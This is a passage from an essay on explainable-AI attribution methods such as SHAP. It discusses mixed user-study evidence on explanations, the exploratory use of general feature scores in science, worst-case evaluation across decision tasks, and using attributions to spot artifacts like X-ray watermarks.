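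An attribution backed by a proof can also fail this test if people misread it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed. Explanations sometimes improve decisions, but several studies found that they made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. People also often believe they understand a model better than they can demonstrate.

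### When nobody can name the task

The case for general-purpose scores is that people often don't know their question in advance. A scientist with 48 measurements per patient may want to know where to look first, and a team can compute one table of SHAP values and return to it when a new question comes up. A task-specific method requires a definition, and ideally a proof, for each question.

Scientists seem to use the scores mostly in this exploratory way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent studies that averaged absolute SHAP values, in fields from medicine to materials science. Most concentrated on the highest-scoring features, and the researchers were cautious about discarding the rest. One study of wastewater treatment picked the top 4 of 32 features for closer examination, and one of ageing picked the top 20 of 48. Closer examination can reveal that a high score is misleading,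 but a wrongly low score is a more serious problem because nobody examines that feature.

Guo and colleagues partly address the problem of users who can't settle on one task. They evaluate an explanation over a class of decision problems and look at the worst case. This can identify an explanation that is better for every problem in the class. But two explanations may each be better for some of the problems, in which case the choice still depends on the task.

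General scores are most useful for raising questions that nobody had thought to ask. An engineer who doesn't know that some X-rays carry a watermark can't design a test for it, but may notice it in an attribution. Many such leads will be false, given that bright watermarks stood out in Clark and colleagues' attributions even for networks that had never seen one in training. But leads are easy to check. Once the engineer has noticed the watermark, the task is clear, and running the model on the image with and without the watermark shows whether it changes the diagnosis for that image.
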